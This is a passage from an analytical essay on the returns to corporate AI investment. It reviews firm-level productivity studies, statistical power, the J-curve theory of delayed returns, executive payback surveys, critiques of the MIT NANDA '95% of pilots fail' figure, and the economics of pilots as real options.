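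In a second model, which uses more banks and a different method, adopters earned 0.42 points *more* on equity. Kikuchi attributes this to selection, because strong banks adopt first, and treats the negative estimate as the true effect. Selection is a reasonable explanation of the positive result, but it doesn't make the negative estimate more reliable. That estimate comes from ten banks in a banking crisis, which is a poor basis for deciding whether AI reduces profit.

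### Twelve thousand European firms

The European evidence comes from a far larger sample and shows a more believable effect. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) matched the European Investment Bank's yearly survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States to company accounts for 2019 to 2024. They classed a firm as an adopter if it reported using "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" in at least part of the business. Big data analytics was common long before ChatGPT, so their results provide little evidence about chatbots or agents in particular.

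Adopters had 16% higher revenue per employee than other firms of similar size and age in the same country, sector and year. Also controlling for assets, debt, profitability and investment reduced the gap to 2.8%. More than four fifths of the apparent advantage came from other differences between the firms, which suggests how large selection bias can be.

To remove the remaining bias, Aldasoro and colleagues used an instrument, which is something that affects whether a firm uses AI but doesn't otherwise affect its results. A lottery for AI licences would be ideal, because winning wouldn't depend on how well a firm is run. Without one, they matched each European firm with the five most similar American firms in the same sector and size class. If at least three of the five used AI, they treated the European firm as a user, whether or not it was one. The idea is that American firms' choices don't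 depend on European policies or on the quality of any one European firm.

On this measure, AI use raised revenue per employee by 4.1%, with a confidence interval from about 0.4% to 7.8%. The estimate for value added per employee, which leaves out bought-in materials and services, was 3.4%. Gains were larger in medium and large firms, and in firms that also invested in software, data or training. The researchers found no clear effect on employment.

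The instrument is much weaker than a lottery. The American firms matched the European one on investment per employee and on whether it had recently innovated, had issued bonds or shares, and monitored its performance against strategic targets. An innovative Spanish firm that monitors its performance closely is therefore matched with American firms that do the same, and such firms tend to use AI. But innovation and good management raise productivity on their own, and the main regression does not hold them constant, so some of the 4.1% may come from being a well-run firm rather than from using AI.

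The 4.1% is the difference in productivity between firms that would be expected to use AI, judging by their American matches, and firms that would not. If firms in the first group were only 25 percentage points more likely to use AI in practice, AI would have to raise each user's productivity by about 16% to account for the whole difference. That is implausibly high, and again suggests that the groups differ in other ways. The study also compares firms with each other, not with their own earlier results.

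Even if the 4.1% is right, it is not a return, because it doesn't subtract costs. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI also raised the average wage by 3.3%. At the example firm, 4.1% more sales is $8.2 million, of which it keeps about $3.3 million after materials, delivery and similar costs. A 3.3% pay rise on a $96 million payroll would use $3.2 million of that. The firm would have about $100,000 left to cover $1.2 million of AI costs, even though its staff would be better off and its measured productivity would be higher.

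### What ChatGPT's usage records add

Annual filings and surveys reveal little about how much a company uses AI, but AI suppliers have exact records. Chatterji and colleagues had access to OpenAI's records of how many people in an organisation used ChatGPT Enterprise each week, how many messages they sent and how much text they got back. OpenAI employs three of the five researchers and paid the other two as contractors.

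The records show that organisations kept increasing their use of ChatGPT after buying it. Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold at organisations that had joined by June 2025. A study that only classes companies as adopters or non-adopters would miss all of that fourfold growth. Use was also widespread within organisations. Six months after adoption, more than half of active users used ChatGPT for documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. The most junior staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same organisation.

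Chatterji and colleagues state that their data do not measure effects on productivity. A message that saves an hour counts the same as one that wastes five minutes. Listed companies that used ChatGPT most heavily had higher revenue per employee, but once the researchers allowed for size, industry and assets, they could not tell whether the two were related. A company without ChatGPT Enterprise may also use Claude or Gemini, or its staff may use ChatGPT through personal accounts. The data would be more useful if someone linked them to the same companies' financial accounts over several years and included other suppliers' customers.

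Such data could also help show whether later adopters will gain as much as early ones. If the first companies to adopt are those with the most to gain, their average return overstates what the next company should expect. Returns may also diminish within a company, because it will probably try the most promising uses first.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. It calculates the share of each firm's 2019 to 2021 payroll that went to occupations whose tasks a language model could do, rather than recording which firms adopted AI. Because ChatGPT did not yet exist, firms could not have chosen their staff in response to it, so this measure of exposure avoids some of the selection problem. The paper then compares how fast productivity rises with exposure among firms below the median and among those above it. A flatter slope in the upper half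 means diminishing returns.

So far Agyekum has tried this method only on 20,000 simulated firms, modelled on Canadian business records, with diminishing returns built in. The method recovered about 70% of the built-in flattening of returns, so it would probably understate diminishing returns in real data. In repeated simulations with 6,000 firms, it detected diminishing returns 93% of the time. Before trusting a difference-in-differences estimate, researchers usually test whether the groups were already moving apart. In the simulations, one standard version of that test raised a false alarm 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%, though the 20% is approximate because there were only 30 runs. Agyekum plans to apply the method to confidential data on real Canadian firms.

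### How many companies a study needs

The simulated adopters gained about 8% in productivity on average, which is a great deal easier to find than the gains that executives report. Revenue per employee goes up and down for many reasons, and a small effect of AI can disappear among them. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none. For two groups of equal size:

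companies needed in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. If growth in revenue per employee has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about a third of companies grow at least 15 points faster or slower than average in any year.

| True effect on revenue per employee | Companies needed in each group |
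|---|---|
| 0.6% | 9,800 |
| 1% | 3,500 |
| 2% | 880 |
| 4% | 220 |
| 10% | 35 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of companies needed to detect it. Detecting an effect of 4%, as in the European study, takes 220 adopters and 220 non-adopters. Detecting 0.6%, the gain implied by American finance chiefs' estimates for 2025, takes 9,800 companies in each group, or 19,600 in total. Chatterji and colleagues had financial data on about 12,000 American listed companies, so even a study of the whole stock market would be too small. If hidden AI use in the comparison group halved the measured difference to 0.3%, the study would need 39,200 companies in each group.

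Researchers can reduce the noise by following companies for several years or by removing sector trends. Halving the standard deviation cuts the number of companies needed by three quarters, to 2,450 in each group to detect a 0.6% effect. Each group would still be nearly five times the size of the S&P 500.

The same arithmetic helps explain the results for large American companies. With 19 companies at level 5 and about 400 others outside technology, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 10% or more in revenue per employee. Yu and colleagues' standard error of 3.8 points implies about the same threshold, so their study could not have reliably detected a gain of 0.6%, or even 4%.

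Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 250 companies in each group, an estimate has to exceed about 2.6% to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.6%, the estimate will be significant only about 7% of the time, and when it is, it will be at least four times too large or have the wrong sign. This is another reason to doubt dramatic figures from 19 companies or 10 banks, especially if researchers and journals are more inclined to publish significant results than null ones.

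A null result is an estimate that can't be distinguished from zero. Suppose a study with 250 companies in each group estimates an effect of exactly zero. Its 95% confidence interval still runs from −2.6% to +2.6%. At the example firm, 2.6% more sales would leave about $2.1 million after the extra costs of supplying them. The firm spent $1.2 million on AI, so its ROI would be about 75%. If sales instead fell by 2.6%, the firm would lose about $2.1 million on top of its AI spending, an ROI of about −275%. A null result in a few hundred companies therefore rules out the largest claims made for AI, such as a 10% rise in productivity within a year, but doesn't show whether the spending paid off.

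## Why returns may come late, and how long waiting is reasonable

A study that finds no effect on profit may have been done too early. A company pays for licences, training and redesigned work from the first month, but the gains may come only after staff have learned the tools and managers have reorganised the work around them. In that case, good and bad investments would both show a poor return in the first year, so anyone arguing for patience needs a way to tell them apart.

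### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, do little unless firms also train workers, redesign processes and invent new products. These intangible investments cost money now and bring in money later, as a machine does. But official statistics miss many of them, and companies generally expense them, as the example firm does with its $290,000 of training and redesign.

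A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce $20 million of goods a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI, and output falls to $18 million. Measured output per worker drops by 10%, although those ten people have developed a better way of working, which isn't counted as output. The next year they return to production and output reaches $23 million. Because the firm has the same staff and machines, its productivity seems to jump by 28%, but part of that jump is the return on the previous year's unrecorded investment.

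Economists calculate productivity growth with an equation known as growth accounting:

output growth = (capital's share of income × capital growth) + (labour's share of income × labour growth) + total factor productivity growth

Total factor productivity is whatever extra capital and labour do not explain. Nobody observes it directly, so any mistake in the other terms ends up in it. Unmeasured intangibles cause two mistakes. Output is too low because it leaves out the intangible assets that firms are building, and capital is too low because it leaves out the ones they already have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the combined error is:

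measured productivity growth − true productivity growth = (intangible capital's income as a share of output × growth of that capital) − (intangible investment as a share of output × growth of that investment)

The table applies this to an invented economy, early and late in the spread of a new technology.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Intangible capital: share of output × growth | 0.5% × 30% = 0.15 points | 6% × 10% = 0.6 points |
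| Intangible investment: share of output × growth | 2% × 50% = 1.0 points | 4% × 5% = 0.2 points |
| **Error in measured productivity growth** | **0.85 points too low** | **0.4 points too high** |

The error dips and then rises over time, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the error to disappear once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the missing assets. If an extra dollar of computer equipment goes with three extra dollars of market value, they attribute the other two to intangibles and the cost of installing the equipment. In the version published in 2021, they calculate that American productivity was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017 once intangibles linked to computer hardware and software are counted. They found that AI's effects were "small but growing", though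 this was years before ChatGPT. The method depends on investors being right, and a high share price can also reflect a monopoly or too much optimism.

The theory is less useful to a finance chief than to a statistician. It assumes that, at the margin, intangible investments are worth what they cost, so it cannot show that a particular company's AI training will pay for itself. It also concerns an error in measured output, which does not affect a return calculated from cash. If the example firm has spent $1.2 million and got back $600,000, it is $600,000 short in cash, even if it has built something valuable.

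### How long earlier technologies took

Productivity gains from earlier technologies took decades to appear. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, steam took nearly 50 years to show up in productivity statistics. In the first 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year. The rate of economic growth then doubled for a decade from 1915.

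The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay in returns from electricity to the time it took to rethink the factory. Many early owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts, belts and floor plan. It took about a generation to get the larger gains, which came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

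Computers followed a similar course. In 1987, roughly two decades into the computer era, the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) adapts Solow's remark to AI.

Given these precedents, it is unsurprising that AI has had little visible effect on national productivity four years after ChatGPT. But they don't justify a company waiting 25 years for a return. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar received in 25 years is worth nine cents today. Much of a national lag is the time most firms take to adopt the technology. A factory owner who bought motors in 1920 could copy a layout that others had already worked out, and may have recovered the cost quickly.

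The list is also a biased sample, because it contains only technologies that eventually succeeded. Many others were still disappointing after two decades, and people rarely cite them as precedents.

### Losses and recovery at American manufacturers

Evidence from individual businesses is scarcer. The most detailed comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by McElheran, Yang and two colleagues, one of them Brynjolfsson. They worked with the Census Bureau to add questions on AI to a compulsory survey of factories. They studied about 28,500 plants in 2021 and, separately, about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2021. This AI predates ChatGPT and includes machine vision, maintenance software and AI-guided robots. Only 23% of plants used any.

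The researchers scored each business on how much AI it used. The table shows what went with a score one standard deviation higher.

| Comparison | Period | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plants with similar size, industry, equipment and management | 2021 | Productivity 1.3% lower |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having the skills | 2021 | Productivity 44% lower |
| Each firm with its own past | 2012 to 2017 | Sales 2.6% lower, value added 1.9% lower |
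| The same firms afterwards, if they survived | 2017 to 2021 | Employment grew 0.8% more, revenue 0.5% more, revenue per employee 0.3% more |

The 44% loss deserves little weight as a general estimate. It relies on an instrument, whether the plant named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. Plants that didn't name it used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and had about 6% lower value added. The method attributes that whole 6% gap to the small difference in AI use, which magnifies the gap about twelvefold. The result would be badly wrong if ambitious, well-run plants are the most likely to notice that they lack AI skills.

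McElheran and colleagues checked for this. In single-plant firms and in workshops that make goods to order, the answer about expertise did not predict AI use, and it did not predict output either, as we'd expect if the instrument worked. But they apply the 44% only to marginal adopters, about 3% of plants, and don't consider it typical, so the losses of 1% to 3% are a better guide.

These losses were more than measurement error. In the instrument-based estimates, plants that used more AI accumulated unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs of a disrupted production process. The losses also don't seem to have appeared simply because struggling plants turned to AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, a companion paper by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its AI use.

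Older businesses lost the most. When firms are compared with their own past, the estimates imply a gain for those younger than about 13 years and a loss for older ones. Older plants also abandoned management practices that had worked well, such as having shop-floor staff review performance figures and making sure they knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of these plants' productivity loss, though that calculation uses the same instrument. Firms that focused more on new products and markets lost less.

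The recovery is harder to establish than the loss. Revenue per employee grew only 0.3% more over four years, after value added had fallen by 1.9%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but at that pace the average firm would need more than 20 years to make up the loss. Younger businesses did better, with about 2% more growth. The data do not show when AI users came out ahead, or the year each firm adopted AI. The researchers also warn that the later figures probably overstate AI's benefits, partly because they leave out firms that closed.

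The study provides fairly good evidence of the dip but captures only the beginning of the rise. Among large listed companies, the evidence for a dip in margins was weaker than the evidence for a later rise. A dip in a factory is also a poor guide to what an office should expect from a chatbot. A vision system that misjudges parts can hold up a production line, while an email assistant that nobody likes mostly wastes its licence fee. A company that has only bought licences therefore has less reason to attribute a poor first year to disruption.

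### Telling delay from failure

In both versions of the running example, the firm's costs stay at $1.2 million a year because it keeps extending the training and redesign to more of its work, and its staff save the same hour a week throughout. In the delayed version, managers gradually find good uses for that hour, and the realised share rises from 25% in the first year to 100% in the fourth, an optimistic assumption. In the failed version, it stays at 25%.

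| Year | Benefits if delayed | Cumulative ROI | Benefits if failed | Cumulative ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.6 million | −50% | $0.6 million | −50% |
| 2 | $1.2 million | −25% | $0.6 million | −50% |
| 3 | $1.8 million | 0% | $0.6 million | −50% |
| 4 | $2.4 million | +25% | $0.6 million | −50% |

The two projects have identical first-year figures, so no accounting method can tell them apart from those figures alone. A firm that cancels every project with a negative first-year return would cancel the good one too, while a firm that never cancels would lose $600,000 a year on the bad one for as long as it lasted.

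Setting an early date to check results lets the firm reasonably continue with a lower chance of success. The first $600,000 is gone either way, so it shouldn't affect the decision. If the project is only delayed, the next three years bring in $1.8 million more than they cost. If it has failed, the firm loses another $600,000 before the second year's results reveal the problem. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 25%, or about 28% with a discount rate of 10%. But if the firm doesn't check until the end of year four, failure costs it a further $1.8 million, and the chance of success must be above 50% without discounting.

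One objection to waiting for returns is that anyone can excuse any result by asking for more time. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring companies' AI opportunities, puts costs in the first 12 to 18 months and value over 24 to 42 months. It says the ROI "is there, but delayed." This delay is an assumption of the model, and no poor result within the first year could count against it.

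The argument that returns depend on rebuilding the work has a similar problem. Dumey (2026), who works for a technology firm that sells such rebuilding, makes this argument to chief executives in *AI won’t pay off for the S&P 493*. The argument may well be right, but if a company rebuilds its work and still sees no return, an advocate can always reply that it should have rebuilt more.

If returns are only delayed, there should be signs of progress before they arrive. For example, employees who are learning to do more with a tool should use it more often or for harder tasks, as they did in organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise. Rising use is weak evidence, though, because people can also use a tool more for work that nobody needs. Falling use is more informative, because it's hard to see how a firm could be learning from a tool that its staff are abandoning.

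Changes to the work itself are stronger evidence. The J-curve is a theory about investment, so it applies only to companies that have made the investment. Computing's *AI yet to deliver promised profits for most firms, Deloitte finds* reports that most firms in a Deloitte survey had not redesigned roles to reflect the automation they expected. A firm that has bought licences but changed nothing else can't expect a return just from waiting. It may still make large gains, but the waiting period should be counted from when it starts redesigning the work.

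Intermediate measures should improve too. If the realised share in the insurer's claims team rose from 25% to 50%, the team would settle about 1.25 extra claims a week instead of 0.6. The insurer could look for that difference across many teams long before it affected profit. For software, it could track the time from a customer's request to a working feature. Hours saved would not distinguish a delayed project from a failed one, because they are the same in both.

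Later groups should also break even sooner than earlier ones. Say the sales department takes three years to recover its costs. If the firm has learned something reusable, the finance department should need less time, because it starts with tested procedures and experienced colleagues. If every department takes three years, the firm is relearning the same lessons. McElheran and colleagues estimate that manufacturing plants without AI became more productive when other plants in the same firm adopted it, which gives some support for reuse, although the estimate relies on a version of the same fragile instrument.

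None of these tests works well if managers choose the measures afterwards, because they can usually find some figure that has gone up. The example firm would have to write down at the start that it expects a realised share of, say, 40% by the end of the second year, and that it will stop if the share is still near 25%.

### Whether new models shorten the wait

AI models change much faster than factories did. Executives interviewed for Deloitte's *AI ROI* (2025), a study of companies in Europe and the Middle East, described new tools that appeared mid-project and changed what people expected from it. A better model might do in a week what staff had spent a year learning to get from the old one, and it might also make what they learned useless.

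Whether a company should start now or wait depends on which of these happens. Over four years, the delayed version of the example project brings in $1.2 million more than it costs. If a rival starts a year later with a better model and can skip the unprofitable first year, it nets $1.8 million by the end of the same four years, so waiting was the better choice. If the rival has to go through the same learning, it only breaks even by then.

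Some of the investment should survive a change of model. Clean data, simpler procedures and a set of test cases for checking output are useful with any supplier's product, but workarounds for one model's typical mistakes are not. If a quarter of the example firm's $520,000 of set-up work became obsolete each year, the firm would have to spend $130,000 a year to replace it.

Some early evidence comes from programming. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where conditions were unusually favourable, output rose for ten months with no clear jump after new model releases. This suggests that developers' experience with the tools mattered more than any single release, and that they did not have to start learning again with each new model.

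A new kind of tool may differ from a better version of the old one. The 24% gain from coding agents at Microsoft appeared in only four months of records. If learning is that quick, executives have less reason to ask for long delays, at least for tools that fit into work a company already measures.

### When companies expect to be paid back

Estimates of how long a return takes vary widely between surveys. Deloitte surveyed 1,854 executives in addition to its interviews. For *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), the edition before the one with the 80% figure, Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective asked 801 decision-makers at American companies about their returns so far and the returns they expected over the next two to three years. RGP, a professional services firm, asked 200 American finance chiefs when they expected a measurable impact.

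PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers payments, has published answers from two groups of executives. *Nearly 4 in 10 CFOs See Gen AI Paying Off* (2026) reports on finance chiefs, and *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* reports on 60 technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue.

| Survey | Date | Return so far | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | August to September 2025 | 15% of generative AI users report a significant, measurable return | Typical use case: under 1 year 6%, 1–2 years 27%, 2–3 years 37%, 3–4 years 25%, longer 5% |
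| Wharton and GBK | 2025 | 74% positive | 82% positive within two to three years |
| RGP | October to November 2025 | 14% see a clear, measurable impact | 66% expect one within two years |
| PYMNTS, finance chiefs | December 2025 | – | 39% expect a very positive return within two years |
| PYMNTS, technology executives | June 2026 | 5% to 10% have a full return | At least half in each industry expect full payback in five to six years |

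The last survey looks contradictory at first, because at least 90% of the same technology executives rated their return over the previous 12 months as positive. Both answers can be true. In its third year, the example firm's benefits exceed its costs by 50%, but it has only just recovered the losses of the first year. An executive there could report a healthy return for the year and no overall profit from the project. (With 60 respondents spread over three industry groups, 5% of a group may also be one person.)

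Part of the difference between Deloitte's two to three years and PYMNTS's five to six is probably that Deloitte asked executives about a typical use case, while PYMNTS asked about a company's investment in new AI. Companies keep adding projects, so their total benefits take longer to catch up with their total costs. If the example firm started an identical project every year, each project would pay back in three years, but the firm as a whole would need four.

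Some of these answers are also based less on experience than they appear to be. ChatGPT was not yet three years old when Deloitte ran its survey, so the 30% who said that a typical use case takes more than three years must have been describing older kinds of AI or making a forecast.

Expectations about returns vary with company size, the respondent's seniority and the type of AI. In the 2025 Wharton survey, 25% of decision-makers at companies with at least $2 billion in revenue said it was too early to tell, compared with 10% or less at smaller companies. Middle managers were twice as likely to say so as vice-presidents and top executives. Deloitte's respondents expected agents to take longer than other generative AI. Half expected a return from agents within one to three years, and another third within three to five.

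Earlier forecasts have a mixed record. The Wharton surveys allow a rough check after one year:

| Share of respondents | 2025, actual | 2025, expected within two to three years | 2026, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive return | 74% | 82% | 80% |
| Significantly or strongly positive return | 35% | 39% | 28% |

The share with any positive return almost reached its target in the first year. The share with a strong return fell, though it should have risen if early projects were maturing. The two surveys used different samples, and the wording of the top answer seems to have changed from "significantly" to "strongly", so the fall may not be real. New projects could also have diluted the results of older ones. Still, these figures don't show the steep rise of a J-curve.

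Other surveys suggest that companies tend to expect too much too soon, as with McKinsey's forecasts of job cuts. Nearly half of the executives in a study by Deloitte and the University of Hong Kong reported results below their expectations, according to HKU's *AI Adoption in Enterprise*. In a British and American survey by the consultancy Emergn, 34% of senior leaders said AI projects were taking longer than anticipated, yet all of them expected a return within two years, according to ITPro's *AI is no longer about experiments. It is about results*.

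The most useful forecast still to check comes from the finance chiefs in the Duke and Federal Reserve survey. Their answers for all of 2026 will show whether the implied gain reached 1.8%, as expected if returns lag by a year. The two-year forecasts from late 2025 can be checked at the end of 2027. If executives then say the return is another two years away, delay will be a much weaker explanation than it is now.

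## How pilots and failed trials change the average return

A cancelled project never earns back its cost, however patient its managers are. Companies run pilots, which are limited trials, before deciding whether to deploy a system widely, because they expect to cancel some projects. The well-known statistic that 95% of business AI pilots fail is a count of these cancellations, so it can't show whether the pilots made or lost money as a group.

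### Why a failure rate is not a return

Suppose a firm runs 20 pilots at $100,000 each. Nineteen return nothing, and the firm deploys the other widely. The table shows two possible values for that success, net of deployment costs.

| | Large success | Modest success |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 20 pilots | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Value of the one success | $4,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Failure rate | 95% | 95% |
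| **ROI on all 20 pilots** | **+100%** | **−25%** |
| ROI on the successful pilot alone | +3,900% | +1,400% |

The failure rate is 95% in both cases, but the firm doubles its money in one and loses a quarter of it in the other. A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee a profit. If ten of the 20 pilots succeeded and each brought in $150,000, the firm would still lose a quarter of its money.

If the firm published only the last row, the modest success would look like a return of 1,400%, although the 20 pilots together lost $500,000.

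Averaging the returns on projects can mislead too, if the projects differ in size. A $10,000 pilot that brings in $100,000 has an ROI of 900%, and a $1 million project that brings in $500,000 has an ROI of −50%. The average of the two is 425%, but the firm spent $1,010,000 and got back $600,000, a loss of 41%. To calculate the return on a set of projects, a firm has to subtract the total costs from the total benefits and divide the result by the total costs.

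### The report behind the 95% figure

The statistic comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, a group that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops technical standards that let AI agents work together. The report's summary puts companies' investment in generative AI at $30 billion to $40 billion and states that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". In August 2025, *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) reported in Fortune that 95% of pilots were failing. Technology shares fell that week, and investors cited the report as one reason, according to *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025).

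Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Estrada, Kahn and INSEAD Knowledge's *The Trap Behind AI Experimentation* all reported 150 interviews and 350 employees surveyed, which made the interview and survey samples look two to three times as large as they were.

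The interviewers asked executives how many pilots they had launched since January 2024, how many were now deployed at scale, and whether any had produced a measurable ROI. Those answers could have given a failure rate for pilots, but the researchers did not publish them, only a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool. The last column below is calculated from the chart's other figures.

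| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes as a share of those that piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose tools, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The summary describes the second row as shares of organisations: 60% evaluated task-specific tools, 20% reached the pilot stage and 5% reached production. So the 5% is a share of all organisations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Elsewhere, Challapally and colleagues treat it as a share of pilots or as a share of tools. For chatbots, they divide the share of organisations that reached production by the share that ran a pilot, and get about 83% (the chart's rounded figures give 80%). The same calculation for task-specific tools would give a success rate of about 25%.

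The 25% figure is the share of organisations that succeeded, not the share of pilots, because an organisation can run many pilots and presumably counts as a success if one of them works. If each organisation ran only one pilot, 75% of pilots failed. If each ran ten, and every pilot had the same independent chance of success, about 97% of pilots could fail and a quarter of the organisations would still have at least one success. The headline failure rate of 95% could therefore be about right by accident, but the published data do not establish it.

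The report also defines success in two ways. A note under the chart defines a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators, and says the researchers measured the effect on ROI six months after the pilot. A pilot that finished in March 2025 could not have had six months of results when the research ended in June. Failure doesn't mean a return of zero under either definition. A tool that saves a little more than it costs would probably fail the first test, and so would one that is a year away from a large saving.

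### What the critics found and what survives

Kevin Werbach, a professor at Wharton, was one of the first to look for the source of the 95% figure in Project NANDA's report. Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, says he read the report several times and still could not tell where the figure came from. If 95% of interviewees had reported zero ROI, he would expect the researchers to say so. He asked Project NANDA to release the data or retract the report.

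In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin points out that 5% of 52 interviews is two or three organisations. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 16%. The corrected figure of 25%, which Wiblin prefers, is even less certain because it covers only the fifth of organisations that ran a pilot, or about ten. If three of those ten succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

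The software engineer Goedecke (2025), in *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, divides the 5% of organisations that succeeded by the 60% that investigated task-specific tools, which gives a success rate of 8.3%. This calculation counts a firm as a failure if it looked at a tool and decided not to try it, though that decision may have been sensible and cost almost nothing.

Goedecke's main objection is that ordinary IT projects fail about as often as AI projects. He cites one study that found an 84% failure rate for IT transformations and another that found 98% for large, complex projects. But success in the second study depended mainly on meeting a reasonable schedule, staying within budget and satisfying users, rather than on a marked effect on profit. And even if AI projects fail no more often than other IT projects, that would not show that AI pays, for the reason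 given in the first table.

*Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) counters the 95% failure rate with a database of more than 130 companies that cite gains from AI. Raynovich concedes that the database is biased because his firm looked for successes. The 95% figure is biased in the opposite direction because it counts organisations that never tried a custom tool as failures. Neither the database nor the 95% figure includes what the projects cost.

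Several critics also note that the report's conclusion serves the interests of the people who wrote it. Challapally and colleagues blame failures on tools that don't learn or remember, and recommend agents that do, naming NANDA's standards as part of the solution. Wiblin says all four of them work on such systems. Kahn agrees that Project NANDA might have an incentive to find fault with current AI, but sees no indication that this incentive skewed the results.

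Another popular finding in the report is that about 67% of partnerships with outside suppliers reached deployment, compared with about 33% of tools that companies built themselves. If so, the overall success rate would be between 33% and 67%, which fits neither 5% nor 25%. In a table on the same page, Challapally and colleagues label almost identical numbers "% of Deployments". These add up to about 100%, so they may be each method's share of the successes. Estrada and Kahn misstate the comparison by writing that internal projects succeeded "one-third as often", which would be 22%. Challapally and colleagues warn that companies that buy may differ from those that build, so this evidence is not a sound basis for choosing between the two.

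The best defence of Challapally and colleagues is their own caveats. They called the findings preliminary and the chart's figures "directionally accurate", because the figures came from interviews rather than company records. They also warned that the sample might be unrepresentative and that six months might be too short to judge complex projects. In an interview with Estrada before most of the criticism appeared, Challapally said companies were often reluctant to share their failure rates, which would make the true rate higher than the reported one. He also said that some large companies' pilots were "really excelling". These caveats would support a rough estimate, but they are hard to reconcile with a flat statement that 95% of organisations get nothing.

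The evidence still supports the narrower finding that, by mid-2025, few of the organisations in the sample had a custom AI tool in production that anyone there said had a marked effect. General-purpose chatbots had spread much further. Wiblin adds that the projects used models from 2024, so the finding is also a poor guide to what pilots achieve now.

The report's figures suggest how a high failure rate could be profitable. Some companies saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing. At $100,000 per pilot, leaving aside the cost of deployment, one year of such savings would pay for 20 to 100 pilots. Challapally and colleagues do not say how many companies saved this much or what they spent to do it, so nobody can calculate the return for the whole group.

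### A pilot as an option

A pilot gives the firm the right to deploy a system widely, with no obligation to do so. Economists call this a real option, by analogy with a financial option to buy shares. Its expected gain depends on three quantities:

expected gain from a pilot = p × V − c

A pilot is worth running if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance that the pilot succeeds, V is the value of deploying the system after paying for the deployment, and c is the cost of the pilot. If the pilot costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of success, V has to exceed $2 million. With a 25% chance, V has to exceed only $400,000. The dispute over the denominator in the NANDA report therefore matters in practice, because the choice of denominator changes the minimum V by a factor of five.

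The option is valuable because the firm can stop the project. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, and is otherwise worth nothing. The expected payoff is $100, which is $10 less than the cost, so nobody should fund the project outright.

Now suppose an investor can first run a test, which has a 10% chance of a good result. After a good result, the project's chance of success is 10%, so its expected value is $1,000 − $110, or $890. After a bad result, the investor stops. The test is therefore worth up to 10% of $890, or $89. It turns an expected loss into an expected gain because the investor pays the $110 only one time in ten. The project's overall chance of success is still 10% of 10%, or 1%.

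This works only if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose an AI system costs $1 million to deploy and brings in $5 million if it works, so V is $4 million. If 5% of ideas work and the pilot always identifies them, each pilot has an expected gain of $100,000. But if the pilot also passes one in ten of the other 95%, the firm has a 9.5% chance of spending $1 million on a useless system, an expected loss of $95,000. That leaves an expected gain of only $5,000 per pilot, and about two thirds of the systems the firm deploys don't work.

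A firm that judges a pilot by asking staff how much time they saved could easily misjudge the result, since even expert programmers have been wrong about whether AI made them faster. When successes are rare, a firm may gain more by measuring its pilots more accurately than by running more of them.

### Why most firms could report no return

Luck makes the results of such a policy hard to interpret. If a firm runs ten pilots and each has an independent 5% chance of success, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that all ten fail. The table shows the expected results for 100 such firms if each spent $1 million on its ten pilots and every success was worth $4 million.

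| Successful pilots | Number of firms | ROI at each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −100% |
| 1 | 32 | +300% |
| 2 | 7 | +700% |
| 3 or more | 1 | +1,100% or more |

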